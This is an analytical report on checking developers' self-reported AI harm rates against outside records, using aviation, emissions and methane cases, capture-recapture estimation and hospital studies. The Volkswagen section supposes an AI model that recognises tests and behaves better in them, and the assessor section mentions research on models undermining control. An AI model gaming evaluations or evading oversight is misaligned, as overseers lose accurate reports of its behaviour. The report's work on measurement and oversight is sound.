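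In a NASA survey, pilots described at least twice as many near midair collisions, bird strikes and runway conflicts as official systems showed, according to an anonymous source in CBS News' *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, an Associated Press story. NASA refused to release the results, saying partly that they could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. It also ordered its contractor to delete the data, but later released an edited version under pressure from Congress. AVweb's *FAA Blunts NASA Safety Data* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, dismissed the survey as "anecdotal evidence" and "pilot perception".

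The survey had problems, so its results don't by themselves show that the two agencies were hiding an embarrassing truth, although NASA's stated reason for withholding the data was a bad one. In the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a committee of aviation and survey experts found that several questions were vague. Even the pilots on the committee disagreed about what counts as a "hard landing". Other questions asked for facts that a pilot would rarely know. From the cockpit, for example, a failed component can look like an engine failure when the engine itself is fine. NASA's team compared pilots' answers about engine failures with FAA data that used a narrower definition, and the press then reported that the FAA was undercounting.

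Some of the numbers were impossible. *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, a chapter of the committee's report, gives the example of landings without clearance at an airport with an active control tower. The survey recorded 541 of them, and one pilot accounted for 303 despite having flown fewer than 14 flights in the period. Four of the 161 pilots who reported such a landing supplied 363 of the total, or 67%. The table shows two more events with the same problem.

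| Event | Total reported | Pilots who reported any | Reported by the few highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing without clearance | 541 | 161 | 363, by 4 pilots |
| Tail striking the runway on landing | 80 | 24 | 59, by 4 pilots |
| Precautionary engine shutdown in flight | 365 | 215 | 129, by 6 pilots |

Either the pilots gave wrong answers or someone entered them incorrectly. The survey software could have prompted interviewers to confirm any implausible number. According to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, NASA had limited such checks partly because it did not want to second-guess the pilots.

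GAO also explains how one event could enter the data several times. Suppose two airliners with two pilots each pass dangerously close to each other. Any of the four pilots could describe the event to an interviewer. If an analyst multiplies the number of near misses per hour flown by the total hours that airliners fly, the event will count twice, once for each aircraft. The estimate could then be double the official count even if the official count had missed nothing.

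This can't explain the gap for bird strikes, which involve only one aircraft. The survey was probably closer to the truth than the official count, because the FAA requires reports to its database only for strikes that cause significant damage. GAO cites estimates that up to 80% of bird strikes never reach the database. The survey also picked up at least one change that was almost certainly real. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the rate at which pilots left the cockpit to deal with passengers fell from about 800 to 300 per 100,000 hours.

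The National Research Council recommended against using the public version of the data for rates or trends. GAO was more favorable, calling the project a successful proof of concept whose flaws a new survey could fix. The two verdicts are compatible because a survey can be a good way to count unreported events and still produce bad numbers if nobody cleans the answers, matches its definitions to the official ones or compares the results with other records. NASA planned working groups to do some of this, but they never received the raw data and disbanded without agreeing on whether it was valid.

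A repeat survey would also have to be large. NASA's contractor calculated that 8,000 interviews a year could reliably detect a 20% change for only about half of the main questions. For events as rare as complete engine failure, detecting such a change would take interviews with about 40,000 pilots.

The survey led to little change. In 2007 NASA handed a web version to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which did not plan to continue it in its original form. An outside check of AI harm could end the same way if its first results contained a few absurd numbers that developers could use to dismiss the rest.

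### Car exhaust

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify that the exhaust meets legal limits. It usually runs the tests itself, on rollers in a laboratory and on a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, for a study that the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned.

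On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit on rollers in a laboratory run by the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road too, except on steep rural climbs. That result largely confirmed BMW's certified figure for this model and made the Volkswagen results more convincing, because it showed that the equipment didn't give high readings for every diesel car.

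Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the cars again in 2015 and found that the fix made little difference. That September, after federal and state regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognize a laboratory test. The software switched the emission controls fully on for the test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

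The European Union had already been preparing a road test, and has required one for new car models since September 2017. At first, a car on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for equipment errors and harder driving conditions.

The Volkswagen case is the closest to AI safety testing, since an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave better in the test. Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to do this, but a model could do it without anyone intending it. The researchers had to measure ordinary driving, because more laboratory tests, however careful, would not have exposed the cars. For a chatbot, that would mean measuring real conversations.

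### Methane from oil and gas

Oil and gas companies sell methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. They mostly calculate their methane emissions by counting their valves, pumps and tanks and multiplying each count by an average leak rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines these reports with other data in a national inventory.

In a 2018 study in *Science*, Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund and colleagues estimated that the US oil and gas industry had emitted 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the EPA's figure. They used measurements taken at oil and gas sites and checked them against readings from aircraft. Satellite data later showed that emissions from the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, were more than twice as high as estimates based on equipment counts. In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on nearly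 a million aerial measurements of sites in six regions. About 3% of the gas produced there was escaping, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory, with regional losses ranging from 0.75% to 9.63%.

Much of the gap came from a few very large leaks. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all emissions from wells. An average leak rate for a working valve doesn't account for a tank that someone has left open, so companies could follow the official method honestly and still report far too little. An AI developer could likewise report a low average rate of bad replies if most of the harm came from a few very long conversations.

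The measurements are also estimates. Aircraft can't detect small leaks, so the researchers had to model them, and a leak may last an hour or a month. Satellites that measure a whole region usually can't identify the company responsible. But the errors in these methods have little in common with errors in a count of valves, and the different methods all indicated that the official figure was too low.

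In 2024 the EPA began to require companies to include large releases in their reports. It also set up a program for approved outside groups to notify the agency of leaks above 100 kilograms an hour. The improvement may not last, because in September 2025 the EPA proposed to suspend most reporting by the oil and gas industry until 2034.

### What made the checks work

Most of the successful checks had four things in common: a countable event, a record made for another purpose, an identifier linking that record to the self-report, and an organization with access to both. The table shows how far three kinds of AI product meet these conditions.

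| Condition | Robotaxis | AI agents that businesses use | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable event | Yes, a crash | Often, such as a deleted database or a wrong payment | For deaths and hospital admissions, but not for dependence or worsening delusions |
| Record made for another purpose | Police reports and insurance claims | Server logs, accounts and some insurance claims | Medical notes and coroners' files, which rarely mention chatbots |
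| Identifier | License plate, operator's name, date and place | Rarely | Almost never |
| Body with access to both | Partly, since regulators see crash reports but not always mileage | Rarely | None |

Two people can usually agree on whether a worker missed a day of work or a car exceeded an emissions limit. They may disagree about what counts as a hard landing, which was a problem for NASA's survey. The clinicians who read the support group's accounts of chatbot-related harm often disagreed about whether delusions were present. A check on chatbots will probably have to start with events that leave less room for judgment, such as psychiatric admissions, even though these cover only part of the harm.

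**A record made for another purpose** is helpful but not essential. Insurers and nurses would have kept their records even if nobody had used them to assess the safety of a drug or a hospital. The emissions researchers made new measurements, which they could do because anyone can drive a Volkswagen or fly over a gas well. Researchers who want to know what happens to a chatbot's users have to rely on other people's records or survey the users, as Instagram surveyed its own.

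Records from different sources are easier to match when they share an identifier. Sentinel can connect a prescription to a later hospital stay because both carry the same insurance number. Accident records are nearly as easy to match. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merged records from 128 aviation sources into 279,485 events, in many cases by the aircraft's registration and the date. For records that lacked such details, software scored possible matches. A check of 60 automatic matches from that step found no errors, so the true error rate is probably below 6%. Identifiers can't make up for missing data, however. The corpus has no data on how much each aircraft flew, so it can't produce accident rates, and it can't estimate how many events all of its sources missed.

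Chatbot records have no identifier equivalent to an aircraft registration that would link them to outside data. A hospital has a patient's name and date of birth, but OpenAI may have only a user's email address. Patients could supply the link by agreeing to share both their medical records and chat history. That would make the sample smaller and less representative, but a few hundred linked cases would show much more about what caused the harm than thousands of separate records.

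HHS OIG could read patients' records and also require hospitals to explain what they had done about each event. No comparable body exists for chatbots. Health agencies can study hospital data but can't search chat logs, and the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers but holds no medical records. One way around this, modeled on Sentinel, would be for a developer to run an outside researcher's program on its own logs and return only totals. No one would have to pool the raw data, but someone would have to verify that the developer had run the program on all its logs.

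Access to outside data is not much use without some power to act on the result. NASA had the survey and the FAA had the official data, but neither agency had to reconcile the two. Most of the inspector general's 2025 recommendations to other health agencies are still open, and one agency closed another recommendation without carrying it out. Volkswagen made excuses for more than a year after the road tests and confessed only when regulators were about to block sales of its new diesel cars.

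## Combining the sources to test a developer's claim

The Swedish researchers used the overlap between the two registers to estimate that 13,522 injuries were missing from both. Ecologists have long used this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many animals live in a lake or forest. It could also estimate how many people chatbots harm without anyone recording it, but only with two lists of cases found in different ways.

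### Estimating missed cases from the overlap of two lists

Suppose a hospital network lists 120 people whose psychosis a chatbot made worse, and a support group lists 80 from the same region and year. Twelve people are on both lists, so the hospitals found 15% of the support group's cases. If those 80 people are typical of everyone affected, the hospitals' 120 patients would also be 15% of the total, which would be 800.

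This simple calculation tends to give too high a total when the lists are short. Statisticians often use a formula by Douglas Chapman instead:

estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of cases on both. The example gives 121 × 81 / 13 − 1, or about 753. The two lists contain 188 different people, so about 565 would be missing from both. With only 12 shared cases, chance alone could put the total between about 400 and 1,100.

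Researchers also have to recognize when two records describe the same person. If they noticed only six of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,399. Missed matches are a serious risk for chatbot harms because the records rarely share an identifier. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes a similar problem in a database of migrant deaths. If staff log only the first few sources that report a shipwreck, the sources will seem to overlap less than they do. The study estimates that the database contains 62% to 81% of the deaths.

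The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that both draw on news reports violate this assumption. In the table, 100 of 1,000 real cases reach the news. Each list includes 60% of those and 5% of the other 900.

| | In the news | Not in the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
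| Cases on each list | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Cases on both lists | 36 | 2 | 38 |

Chapman's formula gives 287, less than a third of the true number. The lists overlap heavily because the same famous cases end up on both, which makes them look nearly complete.

An official estimate of killings by US police had this problem. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two government lists that covered eight years. The lists had 1,681 deaths in common, another 1,939 were only on the first, and 1,704 were only on the second. The bureau estimated a total of 7,427. But 26 states had relied entirely on the media to find deaths for the first list, and a killing that makes the news is probably more likely to enter the second list too. Ball and Lum (2015) argued in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that the estimate was therefore only a lower bound.

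With three or more lists, researchers can measure how strongly the lists depend on each other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, did this for killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, then applied the results to the US data. The estimated total rose to about 10,000, with nearly half of the deaths missing from both lists. This relies on the big assumption that American lists depend on each other as much as lists from countries at war do. But most pairs of lists in all five countries erred in the same direction, so the true total was very likely above 7,427.

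Lists can also overlap too little. A Danish hospital and an English-language support group would share almost no cases, even if each had a fairly complete list of cases among the people it reaches, so the formula would give a total far too high.

The AI incident databases would make a poor pair for capture–recapture because they draw on much of the same news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles that described 36 cases. Comparing these cases with the AI Incident Database might show how many had reached the news, but not how many had occurred. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, gets its largest block of records from one research site, so its counts depend heavily on what that site publishes. Similarly, Kolomiiets could not use capture–recapture on the merged aviation records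 because the two global lists that might have served as a check were already part of the data.

Hospital records and support-group accounts are a more promising pair. Of the 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, 39 mentioned a hospital admission. If those patients agreed, researchers could check whether their hospital notes mentioned a chatbot. If the notes did so for ten of the 39, the records would have captured about 26% of these cases. That figure would probably be too high for patients in general, because people who contact a support group about AI are more likely than others to have told their doctors about it.

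### Testing a 65% cut in bad responses

OpenAI says its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut bad responses in conversations about psychosis and similar symptoms by 65% compared with the August 15 version. An outside researcher could use hospital records to test whether psychiatric cases fell by the same share.

Small counts vary by chance, so the researcher first has to work out how many cases the test needs. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a change when nothing has changed. For two periods of equal length, the number of cases needed in the first period is roughly

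7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²,

where r is the later rate divided by the earlier one. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and the 5% limit. For a 65% fall, r is 0.35, and the formula gives 25 cases before the update, with about nine expected after it. A more exact test would need a few more.

Vanderbilt's records contain about one case a month since the release of GPT-4o, so that hospital alone would need about two years of records on each side of the update. But the August version was ChatGPT's default for only about seven weeks, judging by the name OpenAI gives the updated model, "gpt-5-oct-3". The comparison would therefore be unfair, because the earlier records would mostly reflect older models and the later records would include newer ones.

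Pooled records from 20 similar hospitals would include about 20 cases a month and reach 25 in five or six weeks, just within those seven weeks. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows if cases fell by less than 65%.

| Fall in cases | Cases needed before the update | Time before the update, one hospital | Time before the update, 20 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25 | 2 years | 5 to 6 weeks |
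| 50% | 47 | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| 33% | about 120 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 20% | 353 | 29 years | 18 months |

The study would need the same amount of time again after the update.

Adding more hospitals reduces only the error from chance. If news coverage made doctors everywhere more alert and the share of cases they recorded rose by half, a true fall of 65% would look like a fall of about 48%. To avoid this, hospitals would have to ask every patient the same question in both periods. They should also record when symptoms began, because someone admitted in November may have become ill while using the September model.

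They should also record the product. Bergson and colleagues found ChatGPT named in 15 of their 28 cases. If an update to ChatGPT cut such cases by 65% and left the others unchanged, the total would fall by only 35%, and the test would need about 107 cases instead of 25. Counting only patients whose notes name ChatGPT would bring the number back to 25, which 20 hospitals could reach in about ten weeks.

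### Why cases may not fall as much as bad responses

Even if an update cuts bad responses by 65%, a perfect hospital study might not find a 65% fall in the number of people harmed, because the two don't have to change in proportion. Suppose a user in crisis receives 20 replies, and each has a 10% chance of being bad before the update and a 3.5% chance after it. If one bad reply is enough to cause harm, the share of these users who are harmed falls from 88% to 51%, a drop of 42%. If harm takes five bad replies, the share falls from 4.3% to 0.05%, a drop of almost 99%.

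In real conversations, one bad reply can make the next more likely. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. It also describes how chatbots can disrupt sleep and encourage compulsive use without writing anything overtly unsafe. A system that grades individual replies would miss this kind of harm.

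Some cases may not depend on the quality of the replies. In six of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, the chatbot had become the focus of the patient's delusions. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is a god may go on believing it even after a sensible reply. Users who dislike a more cautious ChatGPT may also switch to another chatbot. OpenAI's figures would then improve while the hospitals' total stayed the same.

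If the number of hospital cases stayed flat, OpenAI's figure for responses could still be correct, but presenting it as evidence of a similar fall in harm would be misleading.

### Natural experiments that need no developer data

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a sudden change in who can use a product, or in which version they get. A *natural experiment* compares outcomes before and after such a change, or between people it affected and people it didn't. The dates of these changes are usually public, so researchers don't need the developer's logs.

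One common design is an *interrupted time series*. Researchers fit a trend to the data before an event, then test whether the outcome jumps or changes direction after it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this design to study how GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 affected the mood and topics of posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The design assumes that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time, and that people recorded or posted about the outcome in the same way throughout.

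*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version to 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, letting each topic's trend change slope at any of 12 major model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers also built a monitoring method that could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before a GPT-4o update drew wide public attention for making the model too sycophantic.

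This is a good argument for monitoring public posts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o harmed anyone, because an attached user may be perfectly well. Twelve releases in three years average one every three months, so almost any change in trend would begin fairly close to a release. Dai and colleagues don't make a formal causal claim, and they warn that Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than ChatGPT users overall.

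A comparison group makes the evidence stronger. In a *difference-in-differences* design, the estimated effect is

(change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in courses where students could easily use AI to do the work for them and in courses where they couldn't. The grades come from the university's own records. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if ChatGPT had not come out. The study names several possible complications, such as new grading policies and changes in how many students used AI.

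**Withdrawn models.** The same design would suit OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after a backlash. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT. If GPT-4o was making patients worse, cases among free users should have fallen from August 2025, while cases among paying users should have fallen only after the final withdrawal. Hospitals could test this by asking patients whether they had paid for ChatGPT.

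The result would still be unclear. Some users found the withdrawal itself distressing, so cases might rise briefly before they fell. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post explaining that ChatGPT may switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation. A patient who chose GPT-4o may therefore have received some of the most important replies from another model.

Character.ai stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots on November 25, 2025. Researchers could compare psychiatric admissions among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after that date. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the app's enforcement of age limits weak, because teenagers can easily sign up with a false age. If 10% of 17-year-olds used the app and four in ten of them kept using it after the change, total admissions in that age group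 would fall by only about 5%, even if the app doubled its users' risk of admission. Detecting this would take about 5,000 admissions before the change, and more with a comparison group. National hospital data might include enough admissions, but a single city's data would not.

An age limit also removes any benefit the app provided. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a teenager who had used a companion app to manage their mental health and lost access because of their age. Comparing admissions would measure the net effect of the harm avoided and the support lost, which is probably what a regulator most wants to know.

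**Outages.** *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the introduction of GPT-4, but most were in the less serious categories. Long outages that affect everybody are rare. During a six-hour outage, 20 hospitals that together see 20 cases a month would expect only 0.17 cases even if the outage changed nothing, so seeing none would be very weak evidence of a change. Outages are more useful for studying frequent events with an immediate effect, such as automated spam or faulty code.

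**National bans.** Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, so its medical records from that period could be compared with those of neighboring countries. But four weeks is too short to study delusions that take months to develop, and people could get around the block with a VPN. A longer ban would be more informative, although the country would probably also have had a lot of news coverage of the chatbot's dangers, which could change what doctors record.

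None of these studies measured harm to patients. Hospitals that begin asking about chatbots now could use the next major release or withdrawal to measure it. Researchers should choose the date, outcome and comparison group in advance, since someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find an effect. They should also run the analysis on an outcome that a chatbot couldn't plausibly change, such as admissions for appendicitis, because if those seem to fall too, something is wrong with the design.

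### Which sources can check which harms

The table compares the main outside sources, along with the reports that companies have to file.

| Source | Coverage | Lag | Main bias | Identifies the product? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Good for common harms, poor below about 1% | Weeks to months | Poor memory and careless answers | If the survey asks | People surveyed |
| Hospital notes | Low, as few mention chatbots | Months to years | Staff who ask find more cases | Sometimes | Patients, not users |
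| Death records | High for deaths, low for a chatbot's role | About three years in the US | Depends on what investigators look for | Rarely | Population |
| Police crash reports | About half of crashes | Months | Minor crashes missing | Yes, for robotaxis | Miles, partly from companies |
| Cybercrime complaints | Low | Months to over a year | Victims may not know AI was involved | Almost never | None |
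| Insurance claims | Insured losses only | Often a year or more | Exclusions and private settlements | Yes for robotaxis, rarely for chatbots | Miles or policies |
| Complaints, reviews and lawsuits | Very low | Days to years | News coverage and lawyers' decisions | Usually | None |
| Donated chat logs | Very low | Months | People with bad experiences share more | Often, sometimes with the version | None |
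| Incident databases | Very low for private harms | Days to months | Journalists' interests | Usually | None |
| Legally required reports | Unknown | Days for regulators, longer or never for the public | Companies that investigate less report less | Yes | Rarely |
| Child abuse reports | What companies detect | 3 to 15 months | Changes in detection | The reporting company, rarely the model | None |
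| Affected parties' server logs | Events on their own systems | None, if someone notices | Agents can look like human visitors | Rarely | Visits to the site |

No single source is strong in every column. The next table pairs sources whose errors have different causes.

| Harm | Start with | Check against |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Police reports | Insurance claims |
| Unsafe health advice or dependence on a chatbot | Surveys of the public | Clinics that ask every patient |
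| Psychosis and mania | Hospitals that ask every patient | Support-group accounts |
| Suicide | Coroners' files | Chat logs from lawsuits |
| Costly mistakes by business agents | Pooled insurance claims | Affected companies' logs |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Victims' server logs | Developers' logs, read by outsiders |
| AI-generated abuse images | Hotlines that search the web | Surveys of teenagers |
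| Fraud | Devices seized from suspects | Surveys of victims |

Some of these pairs of sources are more useful than others. The two robotaxi sources already agree closely on injuries for Waymo, and surveys can give a reasonable estimate of unsafe advice. For suicide and fraud, both sources together would only show that AI was involved in some cases, so it would be very hard to contradict a developer that claimed a low rate of either.

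### What developers would have to disclose

For chatbots, the most useful disclosure would be the number of users by region, age group and month. Hospitals in Tennessee could then divide their cases by the number of ChatGPT users in the state instead of guessing that number from a national survey. Without such figures, writers use whatever totals they can find. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies OpenAI's percentages to 2.4 billion messages and concludes that 2.4 million of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The correct result is 240,000, because OpenAI's figure is 0.01%. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 2.4 billion messages cover a day or a week, which changes the weekly total sevenfold.

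Developers should also publish the dates on which each version reached each country and subscription type, and when their systems switch users between models. Better still, they could release a safety update in randomly chosen regions a few weeks before the rest. Hospitals in the other regions would serve as a comparison group, and the random choice would rule out most other explanations for a difference between the groups. Some users would have to wait longer for a helpful update, but developers often release products gradually anyway.

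A developer should publish its classifier's precision and recall next to any rate the classifier produces, along with the number of conversations that people checked by hand, so that others can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. When the classifier changes, the developer should publish the results of the old and new versions on the same week of traffic. For a claim like the 65% cut, it should also give the starting rate.

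### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Someone also has to verify these figures inside the company. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their staff will work with internal models, training data and monitoring systems that outsiders normally can't see.

None of the four is assigned to check how often ChatGPT's users come to harm. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models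 try to undermine attempts to control them. This work is important, but it won't confirm or refute the 0.07% figure.

The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI show what a check on harm rates might look like. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will have six weeks and won't accept payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI has to approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

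Those last two terms matter a great deal because they at least let a reader see where the assessment was incomplete. They improve on some earlier work, such as METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, which disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so for a harm rate, which nobody can exploit.

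Critics say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

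To check a harm rate, an assessor would need a sample of real conversations chosen without OpenAI's help, but not the model's source code or most internal messages. The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be fairly easy to measure. Clinicians could estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users.

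Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions of other users. If 0.07% of unflagged users showed real signs of psychosis or mania, the assessor would have to check about 140,000 of them to find 100 cases. A second classifier could narrow the search, and clinicians could read extra conversations that OpenAI's classifier had almost flagged. The assessor would still need a smaller random sample of the rest, in case both classifiers missed the same kind of conversation.

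### Privacy and commercial objections

Privacy is a good reason to limit who reads conversations, but not to withhold most of these figures. Version dates and error rates contain no personal data, and a monthly count of users in a large region doesn't identify anyone. A developer could leave out very small groups, as the Danish researchers did with categories of fewer than five patients.

The objection is much stronger for checks that require people to read chats. Someone who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts probably didn't expect an outside psychiatrist to read the conversation. If users learned that outsiders might read such messages, some might stop asking for help. Assessors could remove names, read the chats only on the company's computers and publish only totals, but removing names doesn't fully protect someone who has described their life in detail. Studies that link chats to medical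 records should require each patient's consent.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors could use regional user counts to see where a product is growing. Publishing the counts three months late would make them much less useful to competitors without making them less useful for a hospital study. A developer could also give detailed counts to a statistics agency that published only the resulting rates. People who knew exactly what a classifier misses might be able to evade it, but they couldn't learn how from its overall error rate.

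Honest measurement can make a company look bad. A developer that detects a larger share of its users in crisis will report more of them, and plaintiffs' lawyers may quote the higher number in court, while a competitor that measures nothing has no such number to explain. This gives every developer a reason to wait for the others, so voluntary disclosure will probably remain patchy. A rule that made all large developers publish the same figures, with the same definitions and on the same date, would remove much of the disadvantage of measuring honestly.
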